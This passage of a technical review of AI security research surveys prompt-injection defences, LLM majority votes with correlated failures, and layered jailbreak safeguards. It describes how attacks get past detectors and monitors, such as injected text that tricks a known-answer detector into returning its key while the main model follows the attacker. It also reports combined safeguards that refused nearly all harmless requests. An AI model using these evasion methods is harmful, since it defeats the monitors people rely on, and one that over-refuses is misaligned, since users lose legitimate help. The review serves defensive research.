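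Wang and colleagues then used the best separators and wording to run 1,200 attack texts five times each on four models. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3. These are averages over twelve types of attack, and an attacker would choose the best type. On Llama, asking the model to play a role worked 33% of the time. They left adaptive attacks to future work.

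Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, came close to testing the formula at its limit. They replaced the list with a new 96-bit separator for every request, so the chance of guessing it is about one in 10²⁹. One attack, which combined disguised spelling with false urgency, still succeeded in 38 of 100 attempts on Llama 3.3, and because a correct guess is so unlikely, all of that 38% is P.

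The same attack had succeeded 88 times out of 100 with the original list of 84 separators, so the new ones helped. But a random guess from the original list is right only 1.2% of the time, so preventing correct guesses can't explain a drop of 50 percentage points. The new separators must have changed how the model processed the text, perhaps because they were long and clearly labelled. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack's success rate fell from 45% to 38%, which is within sampling error.

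A secret helps much more when the attack can't work without it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied attacks that disguise hostile text as trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender, rather than as an instruction. In one version, the attacker plants a fake button on a web page with the same identifier as a real one. This worked 33% to 100% of the time on six models when the identifiers were predictable. When they were random, it worked 60% to 100% of the time if the attacker guessed the identifier correctly, and never otherwise.

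Choi and colleagues also added random suffixes to the names of data fields in a complete agent, a system in which a model uses tools such as email and banking software. This reduced the attack success rate only from 49.1% to 28.7%. The attacks that still worked typically added a fake item, such as a bank transaction, to a list, and the agent included it in the total despite its wrong suffix.

### Known-answer detection

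Dorzhiev and Liu also found that when the untrusted text asked the model to repeat its separator, the model did so in all 30 attempts. This does limited damage to their defence, because each request gets a new separator and a leaked one can't be reused. But it shows that hostile text can use a string its author has never seen, which defeats known-answer detection.

Known-answer detection uses a second language model as a detector. The system tells the detector to repeat a random string (the key) and ignore the text that follows, then appends the untrusted text. If the reply doesn't contain the key, the detector has presumably followed some other instruction, so the system rejects the text.

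*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by training the detector to be more vulnerable to prompt injection, so that hostile text would distract it more reliably. In alternating steps, an optimisation program looks for additions to the hostile text that get it past the detector while still fooling the main model, and the detector trains on the results. The attacker may know everything about both models and the wording of the detection instruction, but not the key. A key of seven random capital letters has about eight billion possible values.

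Liu and colleagues reported that DataSentinel wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of hostile ones across seven tasks, including spam detection and summarisation, and nine existing attacks. They also designed three attacks specifically against it. It missed at most 6% of these, except when the application's real task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis, where it missed 87%. In that case the attacker only needs to make the model misjudge the text, which can be done without injecting an instruction.

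*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) identified the premise behind these results. The method relies on the key appearing in the reply only if the detector obeyed the detection instruction, so injected text must be unable to make use of that instruction. But the detector reads both in the same context, so injected text can refer to the detection instruction and the key inside it, even if the attacker doesn't know the key.

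An attacker can write text that has one effect when it follows a detection instruction and another when it doesn't. The detector returns the key, so the system accepts the text. The main model never sees the detection instruction, so it carries out the attacker's task. A longer key doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to guess the key.

When injected text tells the detector to return the key, the detector misses the attack if it obeys either the detection instruction or the injected text, because both lead it to return the key. Training it to prefer injected instructions, as DataSentinel does, makes failures from obeying the detection instruction rarer and failures from obeying the injected text more common.

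Choudhary and colleagues tested the premise with 500 random keys. In 94.8% of cases, DataSentinel's detector returned the key while following the injected text. They then ran the full attack, which needed no access to either model's internals. The detection rate was below 13% for six of the seven injected tasks, and as low as 1.5%. It was 53.5% for summarisation, the task on which Liu and colleagues had trained the detector. Up to 88% of the attack texts both passed the detector and got the main model to do the injected task.

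DataSentinel had caught nearly all instances of one of Liu and colleagues' own attacks, which used a similar conditional structure, but different wording of much the same idea defeated it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also includes DataSentinel among the twelve published defences it evaluates. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) gives an example of an adaptive attack against which DataSentinel failed 100% of the time.

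Choudhary and colleagues also argue that the special training made the detector worse. The trained version missed between 47% and 99% of their attack texts, depending on the task, while the untrained version missed at most 12%. But the untrained version also flagged between 79% and 100% of clean texts, which makes it unusable. A detector that flags almost everything will miss few attacks, so this comparison is weaker evidence against the training than it seems.

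They see no way to repair the method as long as the detector has to follow injected instructions. Without that requirement, the detector would be an ordinary classifier that judges whether a text looks hostile, and the key would serve no purpose.

### Limiting what the system can do

Other defences assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and use ordinary code to limit the consequences. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) does this with an operating-system kernel, the program that controls what other programs may do. The kernel blocks any function the agent has no permission to call, whatever the model outputs. In simulated banking and workplace-chat tasks, this reduced the attack success rate from 46–49% to 6–7%. The model saw the same list of functions in both conditions, so the improvement came from the kernel. But these permissions can't stop an attacker from misusing a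 function the agent needs for its job.

Tests of such systems can also be misleading. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defences in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) used an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions and adjusted its approach after every ten attempts. Fixed markers around the user's text first failed in round 84. A filter that blocked any reply quoting the instructions had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Several of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. The bigger problem is that the test counted a leak only when a reply quoted the secrets or instructions word for word, which is also what the filter looked for. A reply containing a secret in coded form could have passed the filter and been counted as safe.

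The best-known design of this type is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). One model reads only trusted text and decides which tools to use. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an address, but can't use tools. The system labels each value with its origin, and policies written in advance determine which actions may use that value.

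The model that chooses the tools never reads hostile text, so the text can't instruct it, but the text can still supply a false value. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that separating instructions from data is not enough, because hostile data can reach an agent's actions through the arguments of a tool call. CaMeL's full guarantee therefore also requires that the labels follow each value through every step, that the policies forbid every harmful use, and that the code implement both correctly.

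Choi and colleagues tested these premises with 108 attacks that disguised hostile text as trusted data, using GPT-5.2 as the model. CaMeL's policies only reduced the attacks' success rate from 25.0% to 23.1%, partly because a bug removed the labels when the second model extracted values. A strict version, which also tracks indirect influence between values, stopped all 108. Stopping 108 attacks is only enough evidence to claim a success rate below about 3%, so any stronger claim has to rest on the design.

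The strict version was also much less useful. The table compares it with the random field names described above and with Progent, which checks each action against policies but doesn't track where values came from.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

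Choi and colleagues also ran 935 ordinary injections, which tried to give the agent new instructions. Only 0.2% succeeded with no added defence, so GPT-5.2's own training was enough to resist this fixed set of attacks. A defence tested only on this set would have appeared highly effective even if it did nothing.

In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) proves a narrower guarantee. Each input gets a trust level from the channel it came through, with the operator's instructions at the top, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web content. Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest of their levels. A monitor written in ordinary code takes the task from the most trusted channel and allows an outside action only if the inputs controlling that action are trusted enough.

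The theorem states that untrusted input can never change the task or authorise an action. Shkolnikov proved it by having a program check 8,729 combinations of inputs and then showing that further inputs can only lower the trust level. The theorem assumes nothing about the language model, which could come from a malicious supplier. It does assume that the operator assigns every input to the right channel, and that nobody has compromised the monitor or the program that carries out actions.

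The guarantee doesn't cover the text the model writes. To protect that text, the system has the model strip commands from untrusted inputs and then puts each input between random markers. Shkolnikov measures how well these two steps work but leaves them out of the proof. The steps raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%. Against adaptive attackers the share was 87%, with a wide 95% interval (70% to 95%) because there were only 30 scenarios. The successful attacks changed the answer's task or format, for example by turning a summary into a haiku. A more harmful change could mislead a person who acts on the answer.

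The theorem also doesn't seem to rule out the kind of attack that Choi and colleagues studied. Untrusted content can't authorise a payment, but the monitor's rules let it supply values for an action, so a false account number might still end up in a payment that the user requested. Whether a defence should have to prevent this depends on how one defines a successful injection, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) offers machine-checked definitions.

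Shkolnikov reports that the system keeps 96% of the model's normal quality, but this estimate comes from only 30 tasks, and the difference amounts to a single task. The tasks involved answering from supplied text rather than using tools, so the figure isn't comparable with the 36.5% for CaMeL. Rules about untrusted input should reduce usefulness the most when an agent has to act on what it reads, and Shkolnikov didn't measure usefulness on such tasks.

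## Votes among several language models

Ordinary code can limit what an agent does but can't judge whether a text is true, harmful or well argued, so developers often give that job to a language model, and some take a vote among several. The security argument resembles the one for the image classifier with secret splits. Fooling one model may be easy, but fooling most of them at once should be very unlikely. Shi and colleagues used coin flips to make their networks fail independently, but a developer who buys five models from five companies has no such mechanism and has to assume independence.

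### The majority-vote theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet argued that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a version for models under attack. Suppose an attack fools each of k models with probability at most p, where p is below one half and k is odd, and suppose the models fail independently. Then the attack fools a majority with probability at most

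(2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ.

The expression in the outer brackets is below 1, so the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of models, k, grows. The bound is therefore negligible when k is the security parameter. At p = 0.1 the bound is 0.6ᵏ, which falls below 2⁻⁴⁰ at 55 models. The chance that all of m models fail is pᵐ, which is one in a trillion for twelve models that each fail 10% of the time.

That smaller number applies to a system that blocks a text whenever any model flags it, because an attacker then has to evade every model. Such a system also raises more false alarms. If each of ten models independently flags 1% of harmless texts, the system blocks almost 10% of them.

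A Rashomon set is a collection of different models that are about equally accurate on the same task. Hsu and colleagues suggest that if such models are diverse enough, their failures might be "largely independent". They also prove a second theorem that allows some dependence. It assumes that the correlation between any two models' failures is at most ρ, where 0 means that one model's failure gives no information about the other's, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same inputs. The bound becomes

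A / (A + k(½ − p)²), where A = p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The table gives both bounds for models that each fail 10% of the time.

| Assumption about failures | Bound for 55 models | Limit as models are added |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 0 |
| Pairwise correlation of 0 | 1.0% | 0 |
| Pairwise correlation up to 0.1 | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Pairwise correlation up to 0.6 | 25% | 25% |

With any positive ρ, the bound levels off at a constant as more models are added. If ρ is above about 0.2, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a vote among these models will do better than a single one, however many vote. These are only upper bounds, so the real failure rate may be lower.

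The top two rows also differ because zero correlation between every pair is a weaker condition than independence of the whole group. With only zero pairwise correlation, the bound falls in proportion to 1/k, which is not negligible.

### Joint failure of two models

For two models there is an exact formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to study models that check each other. If the models fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

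p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate under independence, and the second is the effect of the correlation. If each model fails on 10% of inputs and ρ = 0.6, both fail together at a rate of 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4% of inputs instead of 1%. The second model then catches only 36% of the first one's failures, while an independent model would catch 90%.

Correlation between models' failures raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when failures are rare. If each model fails once in a thousand inputs, even a correlation of 0.1 makes two models fail together about a hundred times as often as independence predicts. Security claims usually concern rare failures, so a small correlation can invalidate them.

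Gorbett and colleagues paired up 15 models with published weights and measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. They obtained most of the verdicts by applying simple classifiers, called probes, to the models' internal activity. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer choosing a second model would gain more by picking an accurate one than by picking one from a different family.

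### Why pairs are not enough

With three or more models, pairwise correlations no longer determine the co-failure rate, the fraction of inputs on which every model fails. The table shows three possible sets of results for three models on 1,000 questions.

| Questions on which | Independent failures | No question defeats all three | Ten questions defeat all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| no model fails | 729 | 730 | 720 |
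| exactly one fails | 243 | 240 | 270 |
| exactly two fail | 27 | 30 | 0 |
| all three fail | 1 | 0 | 10 |

In every column, each model fails on 100 questions and each pair of models shares 10 failures, so every pairwise correlation is exactly zero. Yet the co-failure rate is 0.1%, zero or 1%, depending on the column, so pairwise measurements alone cannot distinguish these cases.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows how this problem grows with the number of models. Suppose a fraction π of questions defeats every model, and the models fail independently on the rest with probability a. The co-failure rate of m models is then

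π + (1 − π)aᵐ,

which never falls below π. The standard way to extrapolate from pairwise correlations, a statistical model called a Gaussian copula, has no room for questions that defeat everyone. It predicts that the co-failure rate will fall towards zero as models are added. The prediction is exact for two models and eventually becomes too low by an unlimited factor.

### The software experiments

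Software engineers tested the same assumption, that failures are independent, forty years ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the versions without communicating with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before running on a million random inputs. Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry, caused most of the joint failures.

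Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already suggested that this happens because some inputs are hard for everyone. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) writes this explanation as a formula for a program's author and its tester. The chance that both miss a flaw is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their difficulties, which measures how much the same cases are hard for both. The covariance can be positive even if the two never communicate.

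For example, suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no version fails on them. On the remaining 1%, each version fails 60% of the time, independently of the others. A single version then fails on 0.6% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 0.0036% of them, but they actually do so on 0.36%, a hundred times as often. A majority vote of three versions fails on 0.65% of inputs, which is worse than a single version. The rate rises towards 1% as versions are added, because the majority is usually wrong on a hard input. The theorem requires p to be below one half, which is true of the 0.6% average but not of the hard inputs, where p is 60%.

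*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with language models writing the programs. The new experiment used five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting combinations passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Much of the overlap came from a single misunderstanding. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The same mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

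Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption when failure rates have to be extremely low. As with any very small probability, confirming the predicted rate of joint failures would take too many trials.

### Shared errors among language models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of nine language models from seven families adds to a single one. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled, and counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent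 judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

If the correlation stayed the same, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6 independent judges. Changing the wording of the prompt barely affected the result, but asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items (5.1%). If their errors were independent, the chance of this happening on any one item would be about one in 25,000, the product of their individual error rates, and the set would probably contain no such items. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seemed, since 29 of the 319 answers on which all the models agreed (9.1%) were wrong. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

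Some of these errors are debatable, but that can't fully explain why the models err together. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so nine models that share a defensible minority reading would all count as wrong. Yet on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On a different task, choosing the better of two replies, it was equivalent to 1.99.

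The figure of 2.18 also comes from pairwise correlations, so it doesn't determine the co-failure rate. The average judge was wrong 32% of the time, and 0.32 to the power of 2.18 is about 8%, but the observed co-failure rate was 5.1%.

Chen measured the co-failure rate directly, with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). If each model failed independently on half the problems, all 67 would fail on a given problem with probability 2⁻⁶⁷. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pairwise correlation came much closer to the observed rate but predicted only 2.3%, or about eight problems. When Chen tested random groups of models of different sizes, the copula was accurate for pairs, but its error grew steadily with group size.

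Some of the joint failures on the 17 problems may be due to mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading, which count against every model at once. The best single model's score of only 83.6% is a reason to suspect this, because leading models were scoring well above 90% on MATH-500 by 2025. Chen found a similar rate of joint failure on programming problems, which were graded by running the code. All 18 models failed on 5 of 63 problems, but with so few problems the 95% interval for the rate runs from 2.6% to 17.6%.

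Multiple-choice questions gave a very different result. At least one of the 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions, which puts the co-failure rate below about 3%. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 of the questions and had a panel of five language models grade the replies. There were 10 questions (12.7%) that no model answered correctly. The subject matter hadn't changed, so the options must have been hiding joint failures. With 52 models and four options, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer even if none can work it out. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a group of models look much more diverse than it is.

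In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied which models share errors by comparing 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

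Models from the same developer agreed more, but on Helm this added only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a bigger effect. The fitted agreement rate was about 74% for two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average. This suggests that the errors left in better models are more alike, though the agreement rate doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, which falls as they improve.

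A developer may also be unable to tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Adding one of these models to a vote that already included the other would have added little diversity.

### What diversity can still do

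Correlated models can still be worth combining. Ron and colleagues took majority votes in every possible group of three from their 48 programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

That average overstates the benefit of voting, because one program produced more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures. An attacker who can choose the input would also care less about the average than about whether any failing input exists. The tests found one for 44% of single programs and for 32% of the groups of three, a much smaller improvement than in the average.

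The benefit of voting among language models depends on whether the models are about equally accurate. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On a hard set of questions, majority voting was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. But when the models had similar accuracy, voting among three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than voting among three answers from the single best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from the same model.

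In theory, diverse methods can fail together less often than independent ones would. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for another, the covariance in Eckhardt and Lee's explanation becomes negative. Ghanem argues that conventional program analysers and formal proofs are better candidates for this than a second language model, at least for the kinds of flaw they cover, because they don't learn from the same data.

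### Ordinary errors and deliberate attacks

Most of these experiments had no attacker, which limits what they show about security. A low co-failure rate on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a vote will withstand an attacker, who doesn't pick questions at random. In the example with 1% hard inputs, an attacker who can recognise a hard input will beat a large vote almost every time.

A high co-failure rate doesn't prove that a system is insecure. A mathematics problem that no model can solve has no obvious use for an attacker, and an attack that exploits a quirk of one model may not affect the others. But the measurements do show that we can't assume models fail independently just because they come from different developers. A security claim that multiplies their failure rates together needs evidence about how those particular models fail under attack.

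There is less evidence on whether an attack on one model also fools others. Hsu and colleagues attacked the best of a large set of small decision trees and tested whether the altered inputs also fooled the rest. The more a tree's predictions on unaltered inputs differed from those of the attacked tree, the better it tended to resist, and this relationship was strong on four of six datasets. However, the attack targeted only one tree, and Hsu and colleagues don't claim that any measure of diversity guarantees robustness against all adaptive attacks.

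The most encouraging result for language models comes from a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026). Maloyan used an automated search to find text that changes a judge model's verdict. The attack success rate was 73.8% against one small model, Gemma-3-4B. It was 39.4% against a committee of three models, 26.8% against five, and 19.3% against seven different models. Three ordinary filters combined, including one that looks for injected instructions, left the rate at 42.1%.

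The comparison with Gemma exaggerates the benefit, because Gemma was the most vulnerable of the five models that Maloyan attacked individually. Attacks on the most resistant, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded 42.9% of the time. A vote among three models was therefore hardly better than Claude 3 Opus alone, but a vote among seven still cut the success rate by more than half, using about seven times as much computation.

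The majority-vote theorem can't explain this improvement, as Maloyan acknowledges, because the attack fooled some of the models more than half the time. If seven models failed independently, each at the best model's rate of 42.9%, about 35% of attacks would still fool a majority. The committee did better than that, probably because an attack tailored to one model works less well on the others. Between the models with published weights, attacks transferred 50% to 63% of the time. An attacker who can query the whole committee could instead tailor the attack to its majority verdict, which would make imperfect transfer less of an obstacle.

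## Seven safeguards around one language model

The models on Maloyan's committees all did the same job. To protect a chatbot, developers often combine different kinds of safeguard instead, and block a request if any of them flags it. As with the committees, they hope the safeguards fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

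### The safeguards and the attacks

The seven safeguards work in different ways:

- A likelihood filter blocks prompts containing text that is very improbable as ordinary language.
- A token-anomaly statistic looks for unusual words and word fragments.
- Two probes read the protected model's internal activity, one at an early layer of the network and one at a middle layer.
- A guard model, a separate language model with eight billion parameters, checks both the prompt and the reply.
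- A refusal-priming prompt adds instructions that make the protected model readier to refuse.
- A perturbation aggregator makes several altered copies of the prompt, gets a reply to each and sides with the majority. This kind of safeguard has a theorem of its own.

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filters and probes to block about 1% of prompts from a general collection of instructions. They placed the safeguards around Vicuna, which is easy to jailbreak, and Llama-2, which refuses readily. Both models date from 2023 and have seven billion parameters. The test set had 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart.

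The evaluation used two adaptive attacks. One was a genetic search that combined and varied sentences framing the request, trying a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. In the other, a language model revised its prompt based on the target's replies, trying only 24 candidates per request. Each attack ran three times against each safeguard, which gives 300 attempts. A grading model classified the replies as harmful or not. The table shows the results for Vicuna.

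| Safeguard | Attack success, genetic search | Attack success, attacker model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
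| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the genetic search. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. The likelihood filter blocked none of the 100 prompts from the genetic search, although it blocked every prompt in a separate test that added one fixed string to all the requests.

The guard model did much worse against the attacker model than against the genetic search, even though the attacker model had a thirtieth of the budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the genetic search produces prompts that look like jailbreaks, while the attacker model rewrites the request into something the guard classifies as harmless. They add that the guard is still useful because 81% of the attacker model's attempts failed. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard helped little, if at all, against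 this attack.

The refusal-priming prompt showed the opposite pattern. It was useless against the genetic search but the best of the seven against the attacker model, though a larger budget might have changed that. A developer who tested with only one of the two attacks would have been wrong about which safeguard to keep.

### Three measures of joint failure

There are three ways to test whether two safeguards fail together. A tester can attack each one separately and see whether the same requests get through, give both the same prompts and count how many pass both, or attack the assembled system.

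An invented example shows why these measures can disagree. Two filters, A and B, each allow only prompts in a certain style. The attacker changes a request only as much as needed to get it through.

| What the filters miss | Requests on which separate attacks beat both | Resulting prompts that pass both | Requests on which an attack on the pair succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses only French prose, B only English verse | 100% | 0% | 0% |
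| A misses anything in French, B anything in verse | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both miss only French prose | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A misses only French prose, B misses nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two pairs differ only when someone attacks the whole system and tries French verse. The second and third pairs are equally insecure, but only the third fails on the prompts from the separate attacks. The first and last pairs are equally secure, although separate attacks beat both filters in one pair and only filter A in the other. So you can't work out any one of these measures from the other two.

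### Repeating the attack as a control

Alotaibi and Ahmed first calculated, for each pair of safeguards, the correlation between the separate attacks' results on the 100 requests. On Vicuna, the correlations for the 15 pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which suggests that these safeguards may share weaknesses.

Two attacks might succeed on the same requests simply because those requests are easy. Three runs of the genetic search against Vicuna with no safeguards show how large this effect is. The correlations between pairs of runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. At a success rate of 74%, that average means that when one run fails on a request, another fails on it about 72% of the time, compared with 26% if the runs were independent.

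Five of the 15 pairs had correlations above 0.620, but by no more than 0.026. This excess is too small to be meaningful, since the three control values differ from each other by up to 0.094 and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The highest correlation was between the two probes, which use the same network's activations and were trained on the same examples. Even that correlation was indistinguishable from the correlation between two runs of the attack with no safeguards.

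The difficulty of the requests explains most of the correlation. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. With a different statistical method, the share explained by difficulty was 83%. Eckhardt and Lee explained joint failures in software in much the same way.

The result doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently. Multiplying the attack success rates for the six safeguards other than the guard gives 14%, but the genetic search succeeded 57% of the time when it attacked all six together. The control tests only whether any particular pair shares a weakness beyond the ease of the requests. The study found no evidence of such a weakness, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out. A developer therefore can't use these correlations to choose which safeguards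 to combine.

Pairs that include the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values aren't good evidence of diversity, because very different failure rates limit how high a correlation can be. If one safeguard fails on 3% of requests and another on 72%, their correlation can't exceed about 0.11, even if the second fails every time the first does. The guard and the likelihood filter had a correlation of 0.110, about as high as it could be.

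In an earlier version of the study, searches against different safeguards shared the same random numbers, so two safeguards that blocked nothing could face exactly the same search and appear to fail together. The revised version gives every search its own random numbers.

### The same prompts for every safeguard

Next, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from eight genetic searches, one against each safeguard and one against undefended Vicuna, and tested every safeguard on all of them. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with the undefended model, because neither blocked any prompts. The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 prompts and the middle-layer probe 30, so four of the seven safeguards made almost no difference. The guard model blocked 786.

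Counting blocked prompts can also mislead. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, and the results still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295, but these included many that would have succeeded. Testing the undefended model on the same prompts shows which blocked prompts would have succeeded, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including this test. They ran this comparison only once for each model, so they don't know how much the correlations would vary between runs.

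### Attacking the assembled system

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might predict the attack success rate against the combination by assuming that a request is safe if at least one safeguard stopped the attack on it. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, this predicts a rate of 47% on Vicuna, but the measured rate was 57%. The best single safeguard of the six, the aggregator, had a rate of 65%, so combining them gave less than half of the predicted improvement. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards. The success rates against these pairs were 7 to 9 percentage points above the predictions, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

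They attribute these gaps to interactions between the safeguards, but there is a simpler explanation for the pairs. The prediction counts a request as safe if either search happens to fail, so it counts chance failures as protection. If two runs against the undefended model each succeed 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.620, the formula for joint failure of two models predicts that both succeed on about 67% of requests. That is 7 points below 74%, even though there are no safeguards to interact. This effect could account for most of the gap in the pairs, and probably for some of it in the group of six. Whatever the cause, the separate tests overstated the system's safety.

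Luck can't explain the results on harmless requests, because they involve no search. Tested separately, the seven safeguards between them led the model to refuse 60 of the 100 harmless requests. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. The priming prompt and the aggregator both change how the model generates its reply, and together they cause refusals that neither causes alone. On 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, but the assembled system refused 398 (99.5%).

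These refusals added very little security. The genetic search succeeded 2.3% of the time against all seven safeguards and 3.0% against the guard model alone, a difference well within sampling error. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%.

### Llama-2 and the limits of the method

On Llama-2, all 300 attempts by the genetic search failed against all seven safeguards. But the system also refused every harmless request, 100 of 100 on the matched set and 400 of 400 on OR-Bench. Even without safeguards, Llama-2 refused half of the matched set.

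Only 15% of attacks succeeded against the undefended model, too few for a reliable control. The correlation between the first two runs was 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. The third run removed that support, because its correlations with the first two were only 0.237 and 0.171. Difficulty also explained a smaller share of the correlation, 34%. The attacker model's results on Vicuna do support the original finding, since only one pair exceeded the control, by 0.030, and the control values again varied by much more than that.

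On Llama-2, attacks against the perturbation aggregator succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 15% against the undefended model. Most of the difference arose because the search against the aggregator found better prompts, 42% of which also worked on the undefended model. The 15% figure therefore understated what an attacker could do to Llama-2 without safeguards, and any benefit measured from that baseline would also be wrong.

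There is also some doubt about the grading. One author labelled 618 replies, mostly difficult cases, without seeing the automatic graders' verdicts, and judged 494 of them harmful, while the graders judged 402 harmful. Using the author's labels raised the success rates by up to 6 percentage points, but still no pair without the guard had a higher success rate than the control.

The method works only when safeguards fail often enough to compare their failures, so it is least informative about the strongest ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed regard this as an open problem. They tested only single prompts, not conversations, and their results with two small models may not hold for much larger ones.

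### Other tests of layered systems

Studies that use fixed attacks report much better results for layered defences. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of 15 defences. The best combination reduced attack success by an average of 97.4% relative to undefended models and did about as well on two newer models. However, they chose attacks for their success against undefended models, rather than designing attacks to defeat the combinations. They acknowledge this, and also that defences at different stages may interact in ways their selection method ignores.

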